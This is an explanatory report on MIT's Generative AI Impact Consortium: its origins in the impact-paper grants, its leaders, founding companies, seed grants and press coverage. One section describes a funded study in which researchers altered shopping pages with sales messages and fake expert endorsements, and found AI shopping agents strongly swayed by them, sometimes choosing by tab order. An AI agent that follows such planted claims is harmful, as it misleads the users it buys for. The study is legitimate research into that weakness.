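# The founding and February 2025 launch of the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium

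## What is the consortium, and how did MIT come to launch it?

The MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium (MGAIC) is a research partnership between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group of companies. MIT announced it on 3 February 2025 with six founding members: the chipmaker Analog Devices, Coca-Cola, OpenAI, the Indian conglomerate Tata Group, the South Korean mobile operator SK Telecom and the investment firm TWG Global. Generative AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, produce text, images, code or other content. In an industry-university consortium, several companies jointly support research at a university, usually by paying for membership, and in return get contact with its researchers and some influence over what they study.

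InterSystems (2025), a data technology company that works with health records, announced on 30 April that it had joined the consortium as its seventh founding member.

MIT's launch announcement, *Introducing the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium* (MIT, 2025), named Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering and MIT's chief innovation and strategy officer, as the consortium's leader. Tim Kraska, a computer science professor, and Vivek Farias, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, became its faculty co-directors. They worked under a deans' oversight group for generative AI, co-chaired by Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, and Georgia Perakis, interim dean of Sloan. In *Researchers present bold ideas for AI*, MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department (MIT EECS) later described the consortium as "a presidential initiative".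 That fits the public record of its origins, which consists largely of letters from MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, and articles by MIT's own news office. The main outside source is the student newspaper, The Tech, which relied mostly on Kornbluth's emails.

### The impact papers

The consortium grew out of a much smaller program. On 13 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT came out, Kornbluth and MIT's provost, Cynthia Barnhart, offered to pay faculty to write short papers about generative AI and its effects on society. *Call for proposals* (Kornbluth and Barnhart, 2023) said MIT had an opportunity to "inform the public conversation, and foster wise, farsighted policy".

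Applicants had until 15 August to send a one-page abstract and a budget of $50,000 to $100,000. A faculty committee would choose among them by 1 September, and the winning teams would write ten-page "impact papers" by 15 November. Kornbluth and Barnhart wanted roadmaps, policy recommendations and calls for action, and planned to circulate the results to industry leaders, other universities, policymakers and the public. Companies were an audience at this stage, and the call included no request for them to provide money or problems to work on.

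MIT received 75 proposals. According to MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*, three members of a 19-person committee first read each proposal, then four professors, including Huttenlocher, made the final recommendations. MIT funded 27 teams at $50,000 to $70,000 each, well under the ceiling in the call, and gave them an extra month to write. At those rates, the round cost between $1.35 million and $1.9 million.

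The 27 proposals covered subjects including direct democracy, hospitals, school teaching and the labelling of AI-made content. Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross asked whether generative AI can give trustworthy financial advice. Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's attachments to machines, chose "artificial intimacy". Eleven of the proposals had at least one author from the School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences. One project did involve a company directly. Tobias Salz and Mert Demirer planned an experiment with Microsoft to test whether Copilot, its AI assistant, makes software developers more productive.

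Thomas Tull, a member of the engineering school's advisory council, helped MIT pay for the first round, and MIT News' *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars* credited him with contributing to the second. MIT did not publish the amount of either gift. Tull described his support, in terms close to Kornbluth's, as a way to bring about "a meaningful public discourse on this topic".

By the autumn of 2023, Kornbluth wanted to bring together MIT's scattered efforts in two fields first, generative AI and climate change. In *Listening*, her 22 September message to the campus, Kornbluth (2023) listed the impact papers alongside several related projects. MIT experts had prepared a white paper to help Congress decide whether and how to regulate the technology. MIT Work of the Future was bringing together people from industry, policy and academia to study how generative AI tools affect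 job quality and workers' productivity. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, an existing partnership with a single company, co-hosted a student start-up competition. MIT was therefore already working with industry on AI in several places, though the impact papers were still a faculty project.

A month later Kornbluth and Barnhart opened a second round. They told the faculty in *New call for proposals* (Kornbluth and Barnhart, 2023) that the "groundswell of interest and the caliber of the ideas" had made it necessary. They excluded members of teams that had already won and lowered the expected maximum to $70,000. The round drew 53 proposals, and the same committee funded 16.

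Kornbluth announced those awards on 28 March 2024, in the letter releasing the first round's papers. Kornbluth (2024), in *AI Impact Papers*, called the release an "unusual step", because selected MIT experts had read the papers but none had been formally peer reviewed. She justified it by the speed of the field and the size of the consequences. The Tech's *Kornbluth administration provides seed fund for Artificial Intelligence research* (2024) reported 25 preprints, two fewer than the number of teams MIT had funded. In her letter, Kornbluth also thanked Chandrakasan, who would later lead the consortium, for his guidance in planning the grants.

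### Generative AI Week

Between the second call and the second set of awards, MIT held a series of public events. Kornbluth (2023), in *Inviting you to MIT Generative AI Week*, gave the dates as 28 to 30 November and said the aim was to discuss the technology's "implications and possibilities" openly and to showcase MIT's researchers.

The first day was a symposium in Kresge Auditorium, MIT's main hall. The roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in the morning and the media artist Refik Anadol in the afternoon, and panels discussed the foundations, applications, and ethics of generative AI. That evening MIT screened *Another Body*, a documentary about a student who finds deepfake pornography of herself online. Separate half-day symposia later covered education, human and planetary health, creativity, and commerce.

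The commerce session came closest to what the consortium would later do. MIT News' *MIT Generative AI Week fosters dialogue across disciplines* (2023) listed the session's participants as MIT researchers, policymakers working on legislation, venture capitalists, and private equity investors who hoped to gain a competitive advantage from AI tools. Farias, the future co-director of the consortium, chaired the session with the economist Simon Johnson.

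### The letter of September 2024

Kornbluth set out the plan for a consortium on 5 September 2024, in a short section of a long letter about her priorities for the academic year. Most of the letter was about other things, chiefly the university's climate programme and the MIT Collaboratives, a new structure to help faculty work across disciplines.

Kornbluth (2024), in *Institute-level themes and priorities*, began that section with the campus's "surging interest" in what generative AI would do to society. As evidence, she pointed to the hundreds of people who had taken part in the symposium the previous autumn and to the impact papers, which had drawn nearly 150,000 views. She added that the MIT Press was preparing a book of summaries. If the count covers only the 25 preprints from the first round, it comes to about 6,000 views a paper in a little over five months, which is a large readership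 for academic work without peer review. The count doesn't show who the readers were or whether they included any of the policymakers MIT hoped to reach.

Kornbluth then wrote that MIT wanted to tap "significant interest from industry in supporting explorations like these". Support here most naturally means money, but she named no company or sum. The consortium would let faculty and industry work together on "pressing problems that require MIT know-how". It would also hold symposia and workshops, support visiting scientists, offer professional education to the partner companies and give students more chances to interact with them. She did not announce a third round of impact papers.

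The consortium kept at least one of these promises by holding its first symposium on 17 September 2025, again in Kresge Auditorium. MIT News reported an audience of hundreds of researchers, business leaders, educators and students.

The Tech's article on the September letter, *President Kornbluth outlines Institutional priorities for the new year*, attributed the plan to the success of the symposium and the interest in the impact papers. It didn't mention the companies, so a student who relied on it would have taken the consortium for another campus AI programme.

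Kornbluth had promised a launch "later this fall", but it came on 3 February 2025, about six weeks after the calendar autumn ended. Two other projects from the September letter appear to have kept roughly to their timetables. MIT's dated list of the president's letters shows that Kornbluth invited the campus on 4 October to the launch of the humanities collaborative, and on 31 October to the launch of the life sciences and health collaborative. The list has no letter with the consortium in its title until February. No published explanation for the later date has turned up. Agreeing terms with six companies may take longer than starting an internal programme, but that is a guess.

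### The launch

MIT's news office published the launch announcement on 3 February. It consisted largely of quotations from the consortium's leaders and an executive at each of the six companies, and included three broad research questions from Huttenlocher. MIT described the consortium as "established through MIT's Generative AI Week and impact papers".

The people involved bear that out. Chandrakasan had advised on the grants, Huttenlocher had helped choose the winners and Farias had chaired the commerce session. But the purpose had changed. For the impact papers, faculty picked their own subjects, a faculty committee chose among them, MIT and a donor paid, and anyone could read the results. The consortium started from problems that companies wanted solved. Chandrakasan said the members would bring "real-world challenges, data, and expertise", and MIT planned workshops where professors and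 companies would decide together which challenges mattered most. Farias was pleased that the work would run on "timelines [that] align with industry needs".

The intended audience changed as well. Kornbluth and Barnhart had named policymakers among their readers in both calls for impact papers, but MIT mentioned neither policy nor policymakers in the launch announcement. MIT also published no funding amounts in the announcement, whereas Kornbluth and Barnhart had told applicants exactly how much they could request.

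MIT still stated the aim as "societal good", and Farias called the consortium an "open-source initiative" whose members would gain by sharing ideas. MIT's researchers could also still propose their own projects, through a call for proposals later in 2025. But a topic such as direct democracy had been well within the remit of the impact papers, and a professor who wanted to write about it would now need a project that also fitted a programme shaped with companies.

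Tull, who had helped pay for the impact papers, also helped run TWG Global, one of the consortium's founding members. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala pours $10B into TWG Global* (2025) identified him and the financier Mark Walter as the firm's two leaders. MIT did not mention Tull in the launch announcement, and no public account has surfaced of how TWG Global came to join, so it is unknown whether his earlier gifts played any part.

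Kornbluth wrote to the campus the same day, under the title *Launching the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*. The Tech quoted her on "high-risk, high-reward ideas" and on bringing researchers and industry leaders together to find "transformative solutions for real-world challenges". The tone is quite different from that of July 2023, when she and Barnhart gave as much weight to containing AI's risks as to its benefits.

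Kornbluth also gave The Tech an interview that day. *President Kornbluth addresses the Trump administration, generative AI* (2025), which the newspaper published on 20 February, includes only a few lines about the consortium. Her reported answers about AI concerned teaching. MIT was discussing short AI modules for its required courses and a possible computer science requirement, and it still let instructors set their own rules on students' use of AI.

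The article also covered Kornbluth's climate, humanities and health initiatives and undergraduate admissions, but its longest section, about a third of the text, dealt with the Trump administration's policies. "Everything is in flux," Kornbluth told the newspaper. She had been talking to members of Congress about a tax on university endowments and a cap on indirect costs, the share of a research grant that pays for overheads such as lighting. MIT had set up working groups on research funding and immigration, and was considering possible cuts with "no firm guidance" from the government.

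Kornbluth announced the consortium, and the industry interest behind it, two months before the presidential election of November 2024. This timing suggests that fear of losing federal grants does not explain the February 2025 launch, although the two coincided and such fear would give a university reason to welcome corporate partners.

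## What did MIT say the consortium would study, and how does it choose research?

Daniel Huttenlocher framed three questions to guide the consortium, and MIT published them in the launch announcement. The first asks what people and AI can achieve together that neither could alone. The second asks how AI systems and human behaviour affect each other, and how to gain the most from this interaction while avoiding the risks. The third asks how research across disciplines can lead to better, safer AI that improves people's lives.

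Almost any project on generative AI fits at least one of these questions. That breadth suited a programme open to all five of MIT's schools, but it also meant nobody could have predicted from the questions what MIT would fund.

### Technical, economic and social goals

Kraska said everyone accepts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will transform whole industries, but "there's no strong foundation yet around design principles". His technical goal was for researchers to study the technology's building blocks.

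The economic goal was to produce things that companies could use soon. When the consulting firm McKinsey announced that it had joined the consortium as an adviser, Farias said the consortium would judge itself partly by how well it "creates value for businesses and research alike". Perakis expected "many success metrics" and mentioned students meeting companies and companies learning from one another. Neither gave a target that anyone could check later. The two goals can conflict, because design principles may take years to work out and Farias had promised research on industry's timelines.

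The social goal was mainly about work. Kraska compared generative AI to the first commercial computers, such as the UNIVAC that the US Census Bureau received in 1951. He said people feared for their jobs then, and that the clerks who entered data by hand and the human "computers" who did calculations largely disappeared over time, but that they received training for other jobs. He gave no figures on how many found comparable work or how long it took, so the comparison is reassuring but poorly supported.

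MIT planned to help by teaching "global business leaders and employees" how companies use generative AI. Kraska talked mostly about the leaders, although the people who lost their jobs in his own example were clerks. Leaders face hundreds of new papers a day, and he thought the consortium could reduce their fear of missing out.

MIT researchers discussed the question more fully at a 2026 forum that the consortium helped to present. Daniel (2026) reported in *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* that the speakers discussed jobs, elections and public debate. The economist David Autor said he thinks about technology and the value of labour in terms of "how it changes the scarcity of expertise". On that view, workers can keep their jobs and still lose out if AI makes their skills common. The humanities school and MIT's programme on the ethics of computing organised the forum, so it is weak evidence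 of the consortium's own priorities. It does show that the consortium was willing to associate itself with subjects that have no obvious commercial use.

### How much of this is AI safety research?

Huttenlocher wrote of "safer" AI, and Kraska said that work on the fundamentals would make the technology "more effective and safer to use". A Tata executive called data privacy and biased algorithms urgent problems. The safety they had in mind was mostly the kind a company needs before it can offer customers a product. Nobody in the launch announcement mentioned alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe.

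The emphasis was similar at the consortium's symposium that September. In MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?*, Kornbluth asked how people could "confidently rely on it for critical applications in the real world". Professors presented work on systems that show less bias and produce fewer hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. A guest speaker, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed loss of control but said it didn't worry him. He expected engineers to design guardrails that future systems would be unable to escape "by construction". His forecast was about world models, which learn by observing their surroundings and which he and others were still developing.

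MIT also listed "areas of focus" on the consortium's web page. There it used the phrase "human flourishing", which isn't in Huttenlocher's questions, and didn't use the word "safer". These wording choices don't support much of a conclusion, because what looks like a later version of the home page, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium's *Making MGAIC*, has a line about MIT researchers working on "model architecture, safety, and alignment". The only copy found is undated and on an unrelated site, so it isn't clear when MIT added those words.

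The same page includes a project closer to alignment than anything in the launch announcement. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Jacob Andreas and Asuman Ozdaglar planned to work out principles for collaboration between people and AI, then develop learning algorithms that favour transparency and predictability, and measure how AI affects people's decisions.

### Who runs the consortium

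Chandrakasan headed the consortium and chaired its industry advisory board, while the Schwarzman College of Computing administered it. Kornbluth later wrote in MIT's *Provost Anantha Chandrakasan* that Chandrakasan had a "gift for engaging industry allies and donors", and credited him with launching the consortium and securing support for it.

MIT (2025) announced on 16 June that Chandrakasan would become provost on 1 July, less than five months after the launch. He opened the September symposium as provost, and Farias was still a faculty co-lead then. I found no announcement of who has headed the consortium since.

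Companies can join at two levels. Founding members "drive the strategic direction", according to the consortium's later home page, and can pay for projects that MIT researchers propose. Innovation members, the first of whom MIT planned to admit in late 2025, take part in selected activities and can submit project ideas. Companies could still become founding members after the launch, so "founding" refers to a company's rights, not when it joined. McKinsey's role as an adviser is separate from both tiers.

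Perakis described the planned workshops as "a two-way conversation", in which companies would also talk to one another. MIT promised to release all of the consortium's research openly. Farias's view that members gain by sharing ideas is more plausible for members that don't compete, such as Coca-Cola and a chipmaker, than for those that sell AI.

### The first call for proposals

On 10 February, a week after the launch, MIT held an information session on the companies' interests, and it closed the call for submissions on 28 February. According to MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*, nearly 250 faculty members sent in 180 submissions, more than twice as many as the first round of impact papers had drawn.

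MIT awarded seed grants, small sums that let researchers start a project and test an idea, to 55 projects, which would be about 31% of the proposals. The founding companies agreed to fund several more projects. But the MIT Media Lab put the number of seed grants at 36, or 20% of proposals, in *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*. Neither MIT EECS nor the lab explained how it had counted. Over 30 recipients gave five-minute talks at the kickoff event on 13 May, and the lab may have counted only those teams, though this is a guess.

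It is also unclear who chose the winners. MIT News had described how a faculty committee chose the impact papers, but no similar account of the consortium's selection has turned up. The closest is Chandrakasan's remark that the deans of all five schools and the college worked together on "shaping and implementing" the consortium.

Several of the projects that MIT publicised were about education. Ola Ozernov-Palchik, a brain scientist, proposed improving AI reading tutors for children from pre-kindergarten to seventh grade, in the hope of narrowing gaps in literacy. Eric Klopfer and Cynthia Breazeal planned to extend PyTutor, an MIT tutoring program, to teach calculus in high schools where most students belong to minorities.

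Other teams worked on cities and robots. Norhan Bayomi said there was no standard way to compare cities' climate policies and wanted to create one. Paul Liang and Wojciech Matusik had already made a glove that records how people touch and handle things, and planned to build on it so that robots could learn from the recordings.

Anna Huang and Joe Paradiso's project was about "jam_bots", programs that improvise with musicians during live concerts. Daniel reported that a pianist, the MIT graduate Andrew Li, demonstrated the system at the 2026 forum. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (2026), which presents a different accompaniment system, says that Jam_Bot allows free improvisation between people and AI but relies on training in a particular artist's style and on interaction strategies that its designers wrote by hand. The paper expresses doubt that Jam_Bot would work as well in other settings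 or with several users. However, the paper was making the case for its own system, and it isn't clear whether the consortium's grant paid for the version of Jam_Bot it discussed.

No call for proposals from 2026 has turned up.

### A published result: how AI agents shop

Pattie Maes and Manuel Cherep won a grant to study how AI agents' choices differ from people's. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as finding and buying a product online. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, September 2025) reports an experiment on how agents choose, and lists SK Telecom and the consortium as funders. The paper doesn't name the grant, but it appears to come from this project, since Maes is a co-author and the subject is the same.

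The researchers wrote software that intercepts a shopping website's pages and can change them before an agent reads them. They gave each agent two similar products, open in separate browser tabs, and asked it to put the better one in the cart. In the basic version, the two customer ratings differed by at most 10 percentage points, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more than the other. The software then added a sales message to one product or to neither. The ten messages included "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

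Each model completed 1,500 trials, one for each combination of 50 product pairs, ten messages and three conditions (a message on the first product, on the second or on neither). Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models and ran more than 80,000 trials in all. For comparison, they recruited 30 people to make 50 choices each.

Ratings had the largest effect in the basic version. A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models over 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and made OpenAI's o4 Mini 81 points more likely. The effect on people was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, price had the largest effect on most models, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano mostly chose whichever product it saw first.

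The sales messages worked best when products had equal ratings and prices, raising a product's chances by 62 percentage points with GPT-4o and 56 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers added one sentence telling an agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, messages citing experts had almost no effect. When they instead told it that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agent nearly always followed the message and largely ignored price and rating.

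Cherep and colleagues concluded that the agents' biases "exceed human susceptibility across all measured dimensions". Their results support this for ratings but not for sales messages. They tested people only in the basic version, where a message raised a product's chances by 9.9 points and nine of the 17 models reacted less than the people did. The very large effects come from trials that included no people and in which the agents had no other basis for choosing.

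Some of these effects may not be biases. An agent that knows nothing about its user's tastes has good reason to pick the cheaper of two products with the same rating. Choosing by tab order or because of an invented endorsement is much harder to defend, and a dishonest seller could exploit it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Cherep and colleagues released the software openly, so other researchers can test newer models.

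### Can the companies steer the research?

The consortium's founding members pay MIT to study their problems, and they may end up deciding what its researchers look into. They help set the consortium's direction and can fund the projects they like best, and MIT briefed applicants on their interests before the deadline. Even without pressure from the companies, researchers who need money and know what the companies want have a reason to write their proposals to match.

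MIT also has a financial reason to keep the companies happy. An MIT job advertisement that survives on the job site Tallo, *Assistant Director of Industry Engagements*, offered $120,440 to $163,200 a year for a "primary driver" of the consortium's industry growth and "revenue generation strategy". A copy on Teal, another job site, lists duties including raising "significant revenue through memberships, sponsorships, research collaborations, and strategic partnerships". Neither copy has a clear posting date. Universities often hire fundraisers, but this one's success would depend on companies finding membership worth the price.

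MIT's promise of open release answers part of the objection. If MIT keeps it, a company cannot suppress a result it dislikes, although it can still influence which questions researchers ask. The seed grants are better protection, because they far outnumbered the projects that companies funded directly. If a chipmaker and a mobile operator had dictated the list, it probably would not include reading tutors, city climate policy and concert improvisation. But MIT chose to publicise these projects, and they are only a small part of the 55. Selection by independent faculty would also help, if MIT used it.

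The shopping study is an example of how hard it is for an outsider to tell the two kinds of funding apart. The Media Lab listed Maes and Cherep's project among the seed grants, but the paper acknowledges funding from SK Telecom. Either the company paid for a seed grant or the lab included a company project in its list.

The findings show no sign of a sponsor's influence. OpenAI, a founding member, gave the researchers free use of its models, and they reported that some of those models were easy to manipulate. Sponsor influence on the choice of subject is harder to judge. SK Telecom had named AI agents as one of its core businesses at the launch, so the study was useful to it whatever the result. But Maes had been writing about software agents since the 1990s and had little need for SK Telecom to suggest the topic.

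MIT did not publish the membership fees or the size of the seed grants at the launch, and no figure for either has turned up since, which makes it harder to judge how much the companies matter. If the grants were as large as those for the first impact papers, 55 of them would have cost between $2.75 million and $3.85 million. MIT hasn't said how much of the cost the companies covered.

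## Who were the six founding companies, and what did each want?

The six companies came from very different industries. The main evidence of what they wanted is MIT's launch announcement, which quotes one executive from each. MIT chose the quotations for a promotional article, so they may leave out some of the companies' aims.

| Company | Main business | Spokesperson | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
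| Analog Devices | Chips | Alan Lee, chief technology officer | Expert help with problems its own staff can't cover |
| Coca-Cola | Drinks | Pratik Thakar, global head of generative AI | Spreading new AI products through its worldwide business |
| OpenAI | Generative AI models | Anna Makanju, vice president of global impact | Connecting AI research with industry expertise |
| SK Telecom | Mobile networks | Suk-geun Chung, chief AI global officer | Becoming more competitive in AI and selling the results |
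| Tata Group | Conglomerate | Aparna Ganesh, vice president of Tata Sons | Work on AI ethics, and faster adoption of AI |
| TWG Global | Investment | Drew Cukor, head of data and AI transformation | Learning how others adopt AI |

### What the executives said

Analog Devices makes chips that turn sound, motion, temperature and other physical signals into digital data. Lee said the company "can't hire a world-leading expert in every single corner case", meaning every unusual problem that its own engineers aren't equipped to solve. Through the consortium, it could get MIT researchers to work on "problems we care about".

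Lee also said that success would mean better products and faster design cycles, verification (checking that a design works before manufacturing it) and equipment tuning. Analog Devices could measure all of these, although Lee gave no current figures or targets. He added that the company wanted to make the world "a better, more efficient place", which would be much harder to measure.

Chung listed four areas in which he wanted SK Telecom to become more competitive: AI agents, AI chips, data centres and "physical AI", which includes robots. He expected the work with MIT to help the company forecast where the technology was going, develop business models and "drive commercialization". His remarks in the launch announcement did not mention benefits to society. In its own press release, SK Telecom said it also hoped to pass results to a research centre serving the wider SK Group.

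One of SK Telecom's later projects with MIT was less commercial than Chung's remarks would suggest. In *AI That Thinks Twice*, an interview on SK Telecom's website, the MIT computer scientist Yoon Kim described consortium-funded research on test-time training. A language model normally stays unchanged while it answers questions. With test-time training, it first trains briefly on material related to the problem, then answers. Kim said the technique could help SK Telecom's models get more benefit from extra computing power, particularly on reasoning tasks such as mathematics. But he said that it had real drawbacks, that the project was about fundamental algorithms, and that he would be "cautious about predicting product impact".

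Tata's businesses include steel, cars and IT services, and Ganesh spoke for its holding company, Tata Sons. She was the only one of the six executives to name specific harms, saying Tata wanted to work with others on ethics, data privacy and biased algorithms. But she described success as "accelerating AI adoption within Tata companies", producing knowledge they could use and giving customers an advantage. Work on those harms can help adoption, since a company worried about leaking customers' data may hold back from using AI until someone solves the problem. But Tata could also adopt AI quickly while its algorithms stayed biased, and still succeed by Ganesh's measures.

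The trade publication Total Telecom called TWG Global a wealth management company, though MIT didn't explain what it does. Cukor said TWG Global wanted to share its experience and find out how others "are configuring and adopting AI". He valued access to MIT's research but didn't name a subject he wanted studied. For an investment firm, conversations with executives from other industries may be as useful as the research.

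Thakar saw an opportunity for Coca-Cola to "innovate at the speed of AI" and use its global reach to make the results "accessible to everyone". He also said that the company and MIT put equal emphasis on developing the technology legally and ethically. He didn't say what Coca-Cola would develop, but the company later issued a press release linking its membership to the start of a project called "Save the Orange". MIT advertised a look at "engineered plant therapeutics" at a consortium symposium in October 2026. That could be related, since Coca-Cola sells orange juice, but MIT didn't say which company, if any, was behind the work.

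OpenAI was the only member whose main business was building frontier models, the most capable generative AI systems. Makanju said that collaboration between academics, practitioners and AI labs was key to making the technology benefit society, and that OpenAI was eager to connect research with the expertise of different industries. She didn't mention any advantage for OpenAI, but the other five members were all potential customers, and their problems could show OpenAI where its products fell short.

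### How well did these aims fit MIT's?

The executives were generally more specific about commercial aims than social ones. Lee and Chung named the parts of their businesses they wanted to improve, while Makanju and Thakar talked more about society and named no particular problem. Only Lee and Ganesh described what they would count as success for their companies, and nearly everything they listed was a business result. Ganesh's concern about privacy and bias came closest to MIT's stated aim of "tackling challenges before they shape the future in unintended ways".

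Many of the commercial aims are still compatible with MIT's. For example, if MIT researchers helped Analog Devices verify its chips faster, their methods could also help other engineers.

SK Telecom wanted a competitive advantage, which is harder to reconcile with MIT's promise to release the research openly, because its rivals could read the same papers. Members would have to gain their advantage in other ways, such as early contact with researchers or help applying the results. Kim described a similar exchange, in which academics learn from teams building real products and companies learn from people who can explore ideas without short-term pressure.

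MIT has kept some of that contact private. It planned two sessions of faculty talks on "member-directed projects" for the October 2026 symposium, and said it would offer no public stream or recordings, to "maintain privacy and foster candid discussion". MIT can still publish the results, so this doesn't break the promise of open research, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see what the companies asked for.

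None of the six executives mentioned jobs or retraining in the launch announcement, although MIT had made preparing workers for AI one of the consortium's core goals. Faster design cycles at Analog Devices and faster adoption at Tata could let the companies do more with the same employees or employ fewer people. Neither Lee nor Ganesh said which they expected.

The companies' interests could also conflict. SK Telecom develops its own language models. One of them, A.X K1, is in the class of models with 500 billion or more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), according to AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*. In SK Telecom's *SKT’s move to develop its own AI foundation model*, an earlier interview in the same series as Kim's, the company asked Pattie Maes about the advantages of building its own models. Maes, whose study of AI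 shopping agents SK Telecom had helped fund, said a company shouldn't "entirely rely on technology that is controlled by another country", especially when it can't see how the technology works.

Maes's argument also applies to OpenAI, though she didn't mention it, because OpenAI is an American company that keeps the inner workings of its leading models secret. SK Telecom therefore had a strategic reason not to depend on the products of a fellow consortium member. The two companies may also want the same Korean customers, which would give them less reason to share ideas as freely as Farias hoped.

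Kim said South Korea's models remained "meaningfully behind" the best American and Chinese ones, so the rivalry shouldn't be exaggerated. His judgement carries some weight because SK Telecom published it although it was unflattering. Maes's praise for the company's strategy is weaker evidence because SK Telecom chose the questions, including one that asked her to evaluate its competitiveness.

### Who joined after the launch?

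InterSystems, the founding member that joined in April 2025, said that its systems manage more than a billion health records worldwide and that it was the first member focused on healthcare. It wanted to help research practical uses of AI in healthcare, but named no project. Chandrakasan had said at the launch that members would bring data as well as problems, but InterSystems didn't say whether MIT's researchers would get access to any health records. Such access would raise the privacy questions that Ganesh had called urgent.

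Two InterSystems executives, Scott Gnau and Don Woodlock, also joined what the company called the consortium's "independent advisory board". If this is the industry advisory board that Chandrakasan chaired, it was less independent than that label suggests, because its chair ran the consortium and at least two of its members worked for a company in the consortium.

McKinsey and its AI division, QuantumBlack, joined later in 2025 as consulting advisers. McKinsey said the two would be the consortium's "exclusive advisors" and would design "Inspire & Learn" sessions for members, with examples of how companies use generative AI, practical exercises and visits to MIT. Farias also expected McKinsey to help in "shaping our research priorities". That gave some influence over the research to a firm that sells advice on adopting AI and could find clients among the members it was teaching. Delphine Zurkiya,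 a senior partner at McKinsey, said nearly 80% of organisations were using generative AI but most still had to make it pay off on a large scale.

McKinsey listed the original six companies as founding members but left out InterSystems. This was probably an oversight, because MIT's programme for the October 2026 symposium included an InterSystems director, Jeff Fried, on a panel about the future of software.

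By late 2026, no announcement of a company leaving had turned up. Nor had the name of any innovation member, although MIT had expected to have such members by then. The evidence that the original six stayed is stronger for some than for others. MIT Media Lab's *MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium (MGAIC) Symposium* listed Vincent Roche, the chief executive of Analog Devices, as a panellist in September 2025, along with representatives of Coca-Cola and Tata. In its later interview with Kim, SK Telecom named Coca-Cola, OpenAI and itself as participants. The most recent evidence found for TWG Global is its inclusion on McKinsey's list.

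No list of members includes Meta or Amazon, and their places on symposium programmes don't prove membership. Speakers from Meta and Amazon Robotics appeared in 2025, and MIT invited a director from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to join Fried's panel in 2026.

SK Telecom also said the consortium had more than 60 active projects. That is closer to MIT EECS's count of awards from the first call for proposals than to the Media Lab's lower count, although MIT may have added projects since.

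### Two separate deals

OpenAI launched a university programme, NextGenAI, on 4 March 2025, a month after MIT launched the consortium. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI also called its programme a consortium and MIT belongs to both. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches NextGenAI consortium with 15 research institutions and $50M in funding* (2025), OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, computing and access to its models. The 15 institutions included Harvard, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. MIT's students and faculty were to use OpenAI's models and computing power to train and adapt their own models.

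OpenAI set up and pays for NextGenAI, which has many recipients besides MIT, while MIT runs the consortium and OpenAI is one of several members. SiliconANGLE didn't mention MIT's consortium or say how OpenAI would divide the $50 million, so the sum can't be used to work out what OpenAI paid to join. The overlap also makes it harder to tell where some of OpenAI's help came from. For example, OpenAI gave Maes and her colleagues free use of its models for their shopping study, and it could have done so through either programme or neither.

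The second deal was between two founding members. On 19 February 2026, Tata and OpenAI announced a partnership that would give several thousand Tata employees access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. TCS, Tata's IT services company, said it would use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and help sell OpenAI's products to other companies. It also agreed to build data centres in India, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity, with an option to expand to 1 gigawatt. Tata and OpenAI also promised AI training for young people, aiming to improve the livelihoods of at least a million of them.

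The partnership does much of what Ganesh had said Tata wanted from the consortium, since giving thousands of employees ChatGPT is a direct way to speed up adoption. But TCS didn't mention MIT or the consortium in its announcement, and no other source found for this report credits either with the deal. Executives from Tata and OpenAI may have met through the consortium, but a conglomerate of Tata's size would hardly have needed MIT's introduction.

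## How did the press cover the launch?

Press releases from two member companies set off two waves of coverage. Most of the outside reports found from February 2025 followed a release from SK Telecom. Coca-Cola published its own release in September, and food and farming publications covered it.

### SK Telecom's version

SK Telecom issued its release on 4 February, the day after MIT's announcement. MIT had said in its opening paragraphs that the consortium would use AI for "societal good". SK Telecom began by saying it was joining to explore "commercialization and industry implications". It mentioned society alongside industry in the next paragraph, and gave the consortium's goal as "providing practical direction to the AI industry". Chung had also talked about commercialisation in MIT's announcement, but lower down.

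The Manila Times (2025) and TelecomTV published the press release unchanged. The Manila Times received it through PR Newswire, a service that distributes company releases. Four other outlets ran separately written articles. The Korea Times published *SK Telecom to join MIT-led consortium for generative AI*, supplied by the South Korean news agency Yonhap. The other three were the telecoms trade publications RCR Wireless News (*SK Telecom joins MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*), Mobile World Live and Total Telecom. None of the four quoted anyone from outside the consortium.

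Yonhap's report differed most from MIT's account. It presented the partnership as part of SK Telecom's "broader strategies" to improve its AI, and left out two of the other five members, Analog Devices and TWG Global. It quoted only SK Telecom's chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, and didn't mention Kornbluth or Chandrakasan. The photograph of MIT's campus also came from SK Telecom. But The Korea Times described the consortium's subject as commercialisation and "social impact", which is closer to MIT's description than SK Telecom's opening sentence was.

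Mobile World Live led with SK Telecom's plan to extend its AI work to fields such as manufacturing and biotechnology. It listed every member and included Chandrakasan's remark about spreading the benefits of generative AI around the world. Ryu had said he hoped to "leverage" the SK Group's AI capabilities, but Mobile World Live wrote that the company planned to "share" them. A reader could have concluded that SK Telecom was offering its technology to the other members. SK Telecom had instead offered to share its "competitiveness and development strategy", a phrase that none of the four reports explained.

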